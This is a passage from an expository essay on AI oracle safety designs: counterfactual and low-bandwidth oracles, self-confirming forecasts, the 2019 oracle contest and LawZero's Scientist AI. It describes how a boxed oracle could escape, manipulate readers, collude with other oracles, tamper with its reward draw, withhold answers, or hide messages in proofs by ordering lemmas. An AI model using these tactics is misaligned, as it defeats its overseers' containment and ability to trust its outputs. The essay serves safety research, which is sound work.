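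The caveat therefore relies on the oracle's own understanding of "disruptive". According to *Low impact agency* (2023), an AI that judges its own impact needs a default world for comparison, a measure of the changes that humans care about, and a model that predicts what its action will do. Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their default a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They gave the AI the goal

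U = u − μR

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts. One way to measure R uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange, and looks at how far the AI changes the probabilities of their values. This spares the designers from defining harm, but it penalises a cure and a plague alike if they change the world equally. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest loopholes for the effects people want, and somebody then has to specify those.

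The caveat also conflicts with the case for building oracles. The companion paper argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups could all agree on what a safe oracle is, since it only has to stay confined and answer accurately. But they would not agree on which changes to society are too disruptive. If an oracle understands people well enough to judge disruption as they would wish, its designers have already solved much of the problem that the caveat was meant to contain. If it doesn't, the caveat may fail in the unforeseen cases it was meant to cover. An oracle with aims of its own could also use the caveat as an excuse to withhold answers that would expose the oracle.

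The caveat doesn't have to work perfectly to be useful. An oracle with a rough idea of what counts as disruption might still withhold an answer that would start a bank run, and a needless refusal usually deprives the operators of only one answer.

But a refusal can also give the answer away. Suppose the operators believe that a bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing this month. They ask the oracle, which says "It will survive" if that is true and stays silent if the bank will fail. Silence then tells them that the bank will fail. If the oracle also stayed silent at random in half of the harmless cases, silence would raise their estimate only to

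0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 2 per cent

but they would lose half of the harmless answers.

Experiments on language models give some evidence about leaving such judgements to the machine. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models, since overtaken by newer ones, to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests on subjects such as weapons and fraud. Each request came in three wordings, and the models then received the same requests in fresh conversations. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 95.7 per cent of the time. When a model refused some wordings of a request and answered others, accuracy ranged from about 56 to 79 per cent across the four models.

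This tests whether models can predict their own refusals, not whether they can judge disruption well, and a superintelligence might do better at both. GPT-5.2's inconsistency matters more for the caveat. For a quarter of the requests, its decision depended on the wording. If an oracle applied the caveat as inconsistently, operators who were refused could keep rewording the question until they got an answer.

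## Two designs that give the machine no reason to manipulate its readers

The Oxford rules limit what people ask an oracle and what it may reply, but they don't remove any reason it has to manipulate its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that try to remove either the reason or the opportunity. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list.

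Both designs are meant to be safe in a deliberately bad case. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward, and escaping its confinement would bring it the largest reward possible. At least one answer it could give would eventually lead its readers to release it. That answer might be a bribe, a threat or a blueprint with a hidden purpose, and an oracle that finds it will give it, whatever the question was. This assumption may be far too pessimistic, since nobody knows how easily a text can manipulate people. But a design that is safe in this case should also be safe with weaker machines and readers who are harder to manipulate.

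Operators could make the oracle safe by never rewarding it and by switching it off before anyone reads its answer. It would then have no reason to manipulate people, but it would also lack any incentive to answer well.

### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose the operators want to know a company's profit next year. Call the profit F and the oracle's answer o. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens. Usually, say 99 times in 100, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. In the remaining case nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the company to report its profit, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. This is an erasure event, E. The reward is

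R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and S is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score.

The scoring rule has to be proper, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², has this property. If the profit will be either 4 or 8 with equal probability, an answer of 6 has a squared error of 4 in both cases. An answer of 8 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8.

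There are many other proper rules. Take any smooth curve g that bends upward and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. If F has the expected value m, the expected score is the height, at m, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. A curve that bends upward lies above every such line except where they touch. The score therefore peaks when the line touches the curve at m, which means when the oracle answers m.

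For the counterfactual oracle, the expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The answer can't change the probability, because the draw is random. It can't change F either, because in an erasure nobody reads it. The proper rule then does its usual work, and the best answer is

o = E(F | E)

the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast. A message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle earns nothing. In an erasure it has no readers, and in every other case the oracle has already received its zero and shut down. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two parallel worlds, with no path from the world where people read the answer to the reward.

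The oracle must not be able to predict the draw. If it could tell that people would read a particular answer, it would earn zero whatever it said, so it would have no reason to make that answer accurate.

The design allows long answers, and operators can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores. But the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread ones are scored, so a machine must be able to look up the truth afterwards. The question "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful reply only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

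### When a forecast changes the result

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the public saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the actual profit became 70 per cent of the undisturbed profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on the ones the public saw.

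Take the company with an undisturbed profit of 6. The trained oracle forecasts 6, the public reads it, and the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The published forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast of 7.8 would also be too low, because publishing it would raise the profit to 8.88. A forecast o comes true only if o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o, which gives o = 10.5.

A forecast of 10.5 is a self-confirming prediction: it comes true because people read it. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by giving this number, although the company would have made 6 if left alone. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 is wrong about what will happen next, but investors can learn from it what the company is worth without the publicity. When people ask for warnings, they usually want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, somebody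 who asks about future risks hopes the predictions will fail because people act on them. A flood forecast is useful if it leads the town to build a wall that keeps it dry.

Only one forecast comes true for this company. In other cases several may, and the AI's choice among them then depends on how it is scored. Researchers call a forecast that can affect the outcome it predicts a performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the topic. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10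 and 90 per cent, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10 per cent, the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

The problem gets worse if the AI is allowed to exaggerate. If it announces that a run is certain, the run becomes 94.6 per cent likely under the same formula, and the expected squared error drops to 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that only minimised this error would therefore announce the run and very probably cause it.

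Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't fix this in general. For every rule that makes honesty the only best policy in ordinary forecasting, there are cases where a false forecast scores better than the only forecast that would come true. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, they can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but a forecaster might then stand to gain millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

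Sometimes no forecast can come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half. A high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. A correct answer becomes possible if the forecaster gives two probabilities, one with distancing and one without. But as with Hudson's hospital, the forecaster can still gain by steering the officials towards the option that is easier to predict, and the paper proves that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this.

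They offer two ways around it. The officials can reward the forecaster for outcomes that are good for them, but then somebody has to specify what counts as a good outcome. Or they can subtract from the penalty an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that the forecaster gains no advantage from easy cases. The proposed formulas for that estimate need at least two observations of the chosen option, but a question such as whether a particular bank will fail this month provides only one.

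The counterfactual oracle needs neither remedy, because its answer has no effect on the outcome that determines its score. However, its forecasts describe a world that differs from the one its operators live in, and the difference is largest when people take the oracle most seriously.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of permitted answers in advance and leave out any that might lead to the oracle's release, so it can't answer its way out even if it has every reason to escape. The strictest list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

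People read every answer, and the reward follows when they can see how good it was. If the list contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best this week, the reward could be

(n − r) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. With 11 companies, the best share earns 1, the third best 0.8 and the worst 0. People can also award the score by judgement, so this oracle can handle goals that nobody can define exactly. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking which of several research projects is the most promising. The operators would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project did.

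The oracle's reward in each episode must depend on the current answer and nothing later. An oracle whose reward covered many questions could spread a dangerous message over a series of replies, each harmless on its own.

Because people read the answers, self-confirming predictions are possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best when it speaks. Suppose three shares would rise by 10, 4 and 3 per cent without a recommendation. If the oracle's recommendation adds 2 points to a share, the first share rises the most whichever one is recommended, so the question qualifies. If it adds 8 points, the second share would rise by 12 per cent if recommended and the third by 11, so either could beat the first. All three answers would then earn full marks, and the oracle would have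 no reason to name the share that would have won anyway. Asking which of 32 compounds dissolves best in water is safer, because a recommendation doesn't change a compound's solubility. A 2019 contest collected many more questions for both designs.

A short list of safe answers is inconvenient when the question has many possible answers. Suppose the operators trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is on the safe list, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Safe messages can become unsafe when combined. Five bits can encode one letter of the alphabet, for example, and a string of letters can threaten or persuade someone even though a single letter can't.

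Suppose the operators can judge the answer only when they have both halves. If the combined message leads them to release both oracles, each oracle gains by supplying its part. To prevent this, the operators can check the first half by itself, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the next. This works if the question splits into parts that can be checked separately, unlike a password, whose first half can't be confirmed alone. If the question is to factor 8051, the first oracle can answer 83, and the operators can confirm that with one division before they ask for the other factor.

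### Learning from answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle gets feedback only when its answer is erased. If the operators erase one answer in 100 and the oracle needs 500 scored answers to become accurate, they have to ask 50,000 questions. If each question is about a share price three months ahead, they also have to wait three months for each score. Erasing half the answers would speed up training, but the operators would lose half the answers they asked for.

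Developers could train the system on past data first and use erasures only to correct it as the world changes. They should also skip the learning step after every answer that people read. Otherwise the system receives a zero for 99 answers in 100, whether they are good or bad, and may learn very little from the remaining one. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only inside the world model that the machine uses for planning, so the operators never lose a real answer. The forecasts then depend on whether that model is right about a world in which nobody reads them.

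The automatic scorer is another weak point. The safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate it, and during an erasure no person looks at the output, so nobody would notice an attack. The best defense is to keep the scorer very simple. It only needs to store a number, fetch the reported profit from a source fixed in advance, subtract and square. One number in a fixed format leaves far less room for an attack than a page of text would.

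That protects the scorer from the answer, but the draw needs protection too. With the squared error, the oracle loses reward only when an answer is scored, so it would do better if erasures never happened. The designers could add a constant that makes good scores positive, but then it would do better if erasures happened every time. Either way, the oracle gains if it can tamper with the draw. The design also requires the shutdown to work every time and the box to contain the oracle. If containment fails, the careful choice of reward may not help much.

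### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators from asking again after an erasure, even if they needed the answer. The company with an undisturbed profit of 6 shows why. Suppose the operators put the question to a fresh, identical oracle after every erasure until they get an answer they can read. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the public still reads a later oracle's forecast. If all the oracles forecast o, the profit will be 4.2 + 0.6 × o, and the only accurate forecast is 10.5. The forecast is again self-confirming, although every oracle has the counterfactual reward.

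In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the designs, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume that all its future answers would be erased too. The operators could then ask as often as they liked. Armstrong replied that the oracle would be describing a very odd world, in which people keep asking and never see a reply. With an erasure rate of one in 100, three erasures in a row have a probability of one in a million, and the forecast would have to reflect the behavior of frustrated operators. He preferred to make erasures rarer, which reduces the temptation to ask again but also provides less feedback.

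The same problem can arise without anyone asking twice. Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other one. If one would forecast 6 for the company above, the other's best forecast is about 7.8, the first's best forecast is then nearly 8.9, and so on. With an erasure rate of one in 100, the two settle at about 10.4. The public gets almost the same self-confirming forecast as before, although the oracles haven't colluded in the usual sense, since neither has tried to influence anything. To prevent this, the oracles would have to predict a world in which no oracle exists or can be built, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for that.

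The two oracles with 5 bits each do have to collude, and experiments with language models give some evidence about whether they could. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but had no other way to communicate. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two with short horizons charged roughly the competitive price, and a pair with one of each ended about 10 per cent above it.

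This is some support for rewards that end with each episode. But sellers keep prices high because they expect undercutting to start a price war, and that threat works only if they will still be competing later. The two oracles can collude without such a threat, since both gain as soon as the operators read the combined message. A short horizon does not protect the operators if neither oracle's reward has been settled by then.

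The oracles would still have to pick matching halves without talking to each other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by independently choosing the same option. The models often did as well as people or better, but they failed where the obvious choice depended on cultural knowledge. Models from the same family agreed more often, which is a reason to use unrelated systems for the two halves. That may not be enough, because if exactly one of the 1,024 messages would free the oracles, two superintelligent systems could each work out which one it is without sharing any habits.

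Commenters on *Oracle paper* raised a stranger kind of coordination. An oracle might reason that similar oracles in the past probably thought as it does. If it gives an escape answer, that is evidence that they did too, and that one of them may already have escaped and be about to free it before the shutdown. Its answer doesn't cause their escape, so the ban on reading the answer before the shutdown doesn't help. No one knows whether a real system would reason this way, but the reward formula doesn't rule it out.

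### What training leaves open

All of this assumes that the machine pursues the reward in the formula and nothing else. A commenter on *Oracle paper* asked Armstrong why anyone should expect that. He answered that people give the oracle its reward, so they can define it to end with each episode and train the oracle accordingly. His answer explains how designers can specify the reward, but not whether the trained oracle will pursue only that reward.

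Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records. Its forecasts influenced none of the recorded events, so two policies fit the records equally well. One predicts what will happen, including the effect of the forecast, and the other predicts what would have happened without the forecast. For the company with a profit of 6, the first would publish 10.5 and the second 6. Hudson adds that a model could also learn to choose among forecasts by their expected score, and that commercial competition could favour models that influence their readers, even if no developer intended it.

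Erasures during training rule out some of these policies, because they reward the system for predicting the world in which its answer stays hidden. But they don't determine whether the system pursues only its current score or its scores on later questions too. Like Bostrom's oracle, a system that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions would gain from easier questions, and one that minimises its total error would gain if people stopped asking. Either might give the same answers in training as an oracle that pursues only the current score. Later, it could distort a forecast about the world in which its answer stays hidden, to change which questions people ask when they do read the answer.

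However, training may favour honest reporting because it is the simpler policy and scores just as well in training. To choose the forecast with the highest score, a system has to work out the probabilities and then calculate what to report. Honest reporting skips the second step. Rubi and Johannes also think it at least plausible that many training procedures would by default produce a system that pursues only the current score, but they know of no way to make that more likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines a related property, consequence-invariance, for a predictor that its makers train without regard to what its forecasts cause.

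Operators could run a partial test by asking the trained system about companies like the 26 fictional ones and publishing the forecasts. A forecast of 10.5 for the company with a profit of 6 would show that the system takes its own influence into account. A forecast of 6 would be less informative, because a system whose goal covers future questions could give that answer to pass the test.

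## The 2019 contest for safe and useful questions

Operators of a counterfactual oracle need a result that a machine can score later, and operators of a low-bandwidth oracle need a list of answers that they trust. These requirements rule out most of what people would like to ask. In mid-2019 Armstrong offered LessWrong's readers $1,000 for good questions that could still be asked. His announcement, *Contest* (2019), defined a good question as one that gets information out of the oracle without increasing risk.

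The best question for each design would win $350, and another $300 would go to innovative ideas that didn't quite work. Contestants had to say how long each episode lasted and how the operators would calculate the outcome, because the oracle had to receive its reward before the episode ended. This ruled out the most ambitious suggestions. When somebody proposed asking "What is good?", another reader replied that the operators would already need a definition of good to score the answer.

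Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, won the counterfactual prize and shared the low-bandwidth prize with a reader called William_S. Five other people divided the remaining $300. Half of it went to a reader called cousin_it, who had found a flaw that affects the winning approach.

### One project out of a million

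Armstrong's own example extended the research-funding question from his paper with O'Rourke to a million projects. As before, the operators fund team A, chosen by the low-bandwidth oracle, and team B, chosen at random. But now the oracle earns its reward only if the operators judge after a year that team A did better.

The reward depends on how often team A would win, not on the margin. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a great breakthrough, and otherwise no result, would lose about nine comparisons in ten. The oracle would earn more reward by naming a project that reliably does slightly better than average. The reward also hardly distinguishes the best projects from each other, because even the thousandth best of a million beats 99.9 per cent of its rivals.

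Judges who know which team the oracle chose may favour it. To avoid this, one contestant proposed having the oracle rank a million possible experiments while a program keeps the ranking secret. The program picks three at random, people carry them out, and experts rank them by how much people learned from them. The oracle is rewarded only if its order for the three matches the experts' order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Afterwards the program reveals the ten experiments the oracle ranked highest. People could do the three experiments before switching the oracle on, so that it is rewarded almost immediately after giving its ranking.

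For the counterfactual oracle, the operators promise that after an erasure they will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. But the operators find out how that team performs only if it is one of the two drawn. If there are a million teams and one question in 100 leads to an erasure, this happens about once in 50 million questions. The oracle would have to be a good forecaster already, because it could learn almost nothing from its rewards.

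### Asking what people would have written

In Wei Dai's winning entry, the counterfactual oracle predicts the highest-rated posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. After an erasure, an automatic system waits until the period ends and collects those posts, and a machine-learning model scores how closely the forecast resembles them. If there is no erasure, researchers can read the forecast of next month's best work today. The weak point is the scoring model, which the oracle might attack through the text of its forecast. Wei Dai suggested using a simpler measure of similarity if necessary.

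In cousin_it's entry, the operators promise that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they could have sent to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, and its reward would presumably come at the end of the week and depend on how well the prediction matches. The message might contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or lottery numbers, but the oracle can pass on only what it can work out a week early, so it couldn't provide the numbers for a fair lottery.

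In another of Wei Dai's entries, the operators ask the AI to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next. After an erasure, a real committee meets, and the prediction is scored against its recommendation. The committee may also recommend further questions. If a town wants to stop its floods, the AI might first predict that the committee would ask what happens if the town raises its wall. To score the answer to that second question after an erasure, the town has to raise the wall and record the result. Finally, the operators ask what the committee would recommend after reading all the predictions.

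In this entry, a machine immediately carries out the forecast recommendation, so the oracle and committee together work as an agent that acts faster than any real committee could. This removes an oracle's main safety advantage, which is that a person decides whether to act on the answer. With the message from next week, a person still makes that decision.

These entries ask the oracle what people would have produced instead of asking for the solution. Nobody needs a formula for a useful answer, because the people working when the oracle's answer goes unread decide what is useful, and the scorer only measures how closely the answer resembles their work. Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work.

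The device also weakens a common objection to counterfactual questions. These questions assume that nobody will read the answer, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this assumption is false once people have read it, so the answer may not describe the actual world. This is a problem for predicting a share price, which readers can change, but much less of a problem for a piece of research, because a sound argument that somebody would have written next month is still sound if people read it today.

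### The limit of human work

One reader wanted to know how important coffee is to the American economy. Another suggested asking the counterfactual oracle for an essay and, after an erasure, having an expert write the best essay possible for comparison. The same reader warned that this would give only human-level performance. The oracle would lose marks for using knowledge the expert lacked, and would score best by reproducing the expert's mistakes.

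One contestant proposed asking the AI what he or she would think about a problem after working on it for ten years. Allowing more time helps up to a point, but somebody has to spend those ten years on the problem before the AI's answer can be scored.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, applied the same idea to language models, which learn by predicting text. Operators could give a model the opening of an Alignment Forum page dated 2050 and let it predict the rest. The models of the time seemed mostly to predict what a present-day writer would put under a false date. A model that predicts only present-day writers can't show abilities they lack, even if it has them itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggested training on text in order of date, or labelling every document with its date and source, so that the model learns to forecast future text. They expected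 such methods to yield human-level or slightly superhuman work.

Evan Hubinger had already tried to raise the limit in his contest entry, which lets the person who answers after an erasure ask the oracle smaller questions. Suppose that person splits the problem into ten parts, and that people would split each part into ten, and each of those into ten again. The oracle is then forecasting the combined result of 1,000 small pieces of work, which may be far more than one expert could do.

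But somebody reads the smaller answers, so the oracle can influence the result it has to predict. One reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument. People would repeat it, every forecast would match the result, and the original problem would remain unsolved. If nobody may read the smaller answers, people have to do all 1,000 pieces by hand before anyone can score the oracle. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, won $50 for his critique of the entry. He objected to reasoning from incentives at all, because training may not produce a system that avoids manipulation even if manipulation earns no reward.

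The two winning low-bandwidth submissions can produce results beyond human ability because they don't ask the oracle for work that humans would produce. William_S proposed having people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one criticism, and the operators pick another at random. The operators spend a fixed period thinking about both, and the oracle earns its reward if its choice proved more useful. A superhuman oracle could direct the operators to a fatal flaw they would otherwise have ignored, and they would still judge the flaw for themselves.

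In his low-bandwidth entry, Wei Dai proposes asking the AI where to find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned. The AI answers with map coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. If investigators find enough evidence there, they search the suspects more thoroughly, and the AI's reward then depends on how serious the crime is. Finding the right place may take superhuman ability, but ordinary investigators can search it.

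The list of permitted answers is long, however. Dividing the Earth's surface into 100-metre squares gives about 51 billion squares, and ten possible hiding places in each make half a trillion answers. Nobody can approve them one at a time, and a wrong answer sends investigators to an innocent person. Wei Dai acknowledged that the scheme could implement "a minimally intrusive police state".

### Messages from a future hostile system

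The counterfactual reward removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, but the text it predicts may come from a system that has such an incentive. A reader asked Wei Dai what would happen if another AI would have written some of the forum posts. An accurate forecast would reproduce that AI's text. For example, a hostile AI might escape during the week after an erasure and write the message that the oracle had to predict. If there is no erasure and people read the forecast, they would receive the hostile message a week early, and it might persuade them to build the hostile AI sooner. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team, which would be harder for an outside system to reach.

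A hostile AI might not choose to write such a message. The forecast stays hidden in the world where the AI writes it, so the message has no effect there. The AI would have to give something up to gain influence in a world that, from its point of view, never happened. Decision theorists call this kind of choice counterfactual mugging and disagree about whether a rational agent would make the sacrifice.

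Language models can produce hostile text even without such a motive, if operators ask for something improbable enough. Hubinger and colleagues feared that a model asked for a complete solution to AI safety, written now, might infer that a hostile superintelligence had written it. For illustration, suppose that the chance of people writing such a solution this year is one in 100,000, and the chance of a hostile system producing a convincing imitation is one in 10,000. Given that the text exists, the probability that it is hostile is

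0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 91 per cent

so an accurate predictor would usually write the imitation.

A $150 prize went to cousin_it for pointing out a flaw that lets a hostile AI's text reach people earlier than a single forecast would allow. Suppose each oracle forecasts a message 30 days ahead, and a hostile AI will appear in 60 days. An oracle consulted on day 35 predicts the message of day 65, which the hostile AI writes. People read the prediction and may copy it into their own message on day 35. An oracle consulted on day 5 predicts that message, so text from day 65 arrives two months early although no oracle looks more than one month ahead. With enough overlapping forecasts, a message could arrive decades early.

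The first remedy cousin_it considered was never to use one oracle during another's forecast period. This would need worldwide agreement, and people would be tempted to break it for an advantage. The restriction would also remove most of the benefit. With one 30-day forecast every 30 days, researchers gain a month of work for each month they do themselves, so their pace at most doubles. If they could ask every day, they could in principle gain a month of work each day, though they could hardly read it that fast.

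The discussion in *Contest* led to a lighter rule, under which people stop using oracles for 30 days only after a 30-day oracle has an erasure. The forecast then describes a month in which nobody reads any oracle's answer, so it cannot pick up a message from further in the future. At one question a day and one erasure in 100, the operators would lose about 23 per cent of their time to these pauses. Since erasures are rare, they could insure against the lost time. But the pause has to cover everybody's oracles, including those of competitors, who may not know that an erasure has happened.

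The pause breaks the chain but does not protect against a hostile AI that appears on its own within the 30 days. If the chance of this is 1 per cent for each forecast, and the oracle returns one of the possible texts at random, 50 independent forecasts have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one hostile message. An oracle that returned only the most likely text would usually leave out such messages, as long as a takeover remained improbable.

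One contestant proposed drawing 100 possible messages without letting anyone read them. A program would answer questions about the whole collection, adding enough random noise that no single message could change the probability of any reply by more than about 1 per cent. Even ten hostile messages could raise that probability by only about 10 per cent, because 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.10. This works for questions such as how many of the messages sound panicked, but not for reading next month's research, which was the reason for asking.

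Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. Suppose one action on the approved list would stop a hostile AI from taking over. If the hostile AI took over before the oracle's reward was due, it could give the oracle the maximum reward, so the oracle has a reason to recommend a different action.

### Hidden messages in correct proofs

Some contestants asked for mathematical proofs in a formal language instead of predictions of human work. A proof assistant can score a proof as soon as it has checked it, and the proof can be one that no human would have found. One contestant assumed that a correct formal proof could not contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily write one that did by adding unnecessary lemmas (intermediate results) and extra steps.

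Even a proof with nothing added leaves its author many free choices. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and the proof assistant accepts all of them. The choice of order can therefore encode 61 bits, enough for a twelve-letter message. A person would probably never notice the message, but another AI system that helps people understand the proof might.

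The contestants' main remedy was to accept only the shortest proof, which has no room for additions. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) had worked out how to find it with a hostile machine, which he called a genie. A filter checks the genie's proof and reveals only whether it is valid. The operators use a new genie for each question, freeing it if it succeeds and destroying it if it fails. They first ask for a proof one bit long, then two, and so on until a genie succeeds. Next they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and then settle each remaining bit in the same way. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, and no genie has chosen it.

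A genie can pretend it failed to find a proof, even though it can't fake a valid one. If the early genies withhold the short proofs and accept destruction, the operators move on to longer ones, until a proof has room for a message that serves all the genies. Christiano at first argued that no genie would sacrifice itself for the others. He later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and credited Wei Dai and cousin_it with the objections.

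A contestant in 2019 suggested preventing false failures by requiring the oracle to also prove to the checker that no shorter proof exists. People would never see this second proof. But it would have to rule out every shorter proof, so it may be far longer than the original or beyond the oracle's ability. As a weaker safeguard, operators could use a trusted program that deletes unused steps and puts independent lemmas in a standard order. This would remove all 61 bits in the example above, but the oracle could still hide a message in its choice of lemmas.

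## LawZero's Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals

Most entries in the 2019 contest assumed an oracle that pursues exactly the reward its designers chose, and Christiano objected that training may not produce such an oracle. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train a system that learns to predict the world without acquiring any goals in it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build this system, which he calls Scientist AI.

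Today's language models are trained first to imitate human text and then, through rewards, to give answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that the first stage can pass on human drives and the second can teach a model to seek approval, leaving it with goals nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and the design is meant to increase the first while limiting the other two. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the safety of the central component, the Predictor.

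### Questions as probabilities

The Predictor answers only one kind of question, which is how probable a statement y is if another statement x is true. A town might ask about these two:

x: "The town raises its flood wall by one metre this year."

y: "The river floods the town at least once in the next 20 years."

The answer, written Q(y | x), is a number such as 0.15. Each of the two statements must be either true or false, which rules out "Red is the best colour" but allows "Yoshua prefers red to other colours".

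Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting probabilities (the prior) and a fixed body of evidence. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, which describe how some things cause others, and it favours the shorter ones. Suppose that only two models of the river were possible and that they started out equally probable. The first gave the floods on record a 60 per cent chance and the second gave them 20 per cent, so the record raises the first model to 0.75 and lowers the second to 0.25. If the models put the risk with the higher wall at 10 and 30 per cent, the posterior is

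0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible model, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. A second component, the Explainer, can propose relevant statements, such as "Farmers upstream have drained the marshes". The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch.

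If the Predictor gives a wall design a 98 per cent chance of lasting a century, the town still has to trust that number, because a probability is not a certificate. The design also has to come from somewhere else, such as a program that proposes thousands of walls and has the Predictor rate each one. In the terms of the Oxford rules, the Predictor makes predictions, and other software has to turn them into answers to problems.

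### Separating claims from facts

Much of what people write is mistaken or insincere. Before training, software has to convert every source into records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Bengio's team call this contextualisation. One of their examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, and the sentence could be written in two ways:

"In 2025 the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s²."

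"The Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s²."

Only the first goes into the training data, and it is true because the society did make the claim. The second is a hypothesis, and the predictor should give it a probability close to zero because almost all the other evidence contradicts it. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

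The distinction changes what a system can learn from repeated claims. Suppose a drug has a 1 per cent chance of working, and an article is three times as likely to praise it if it works as if it doesn't. Ten articles praising the drug, each based on a separate test, multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability to 99.8 per cent. If all ten copied one press release, they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability is about 3 per cent. The records include each article's source and date, which help the Predictor distinguish these cases. A system that only learns to write the next article would praise the drug in both.

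Hubinger and colleagues also suggested labelling documents with their dates and sources, but their model would still predict what somebody would write. Scientist AI's operators instead ask it about the world, so its answers need not be limited to what human experts could have written.

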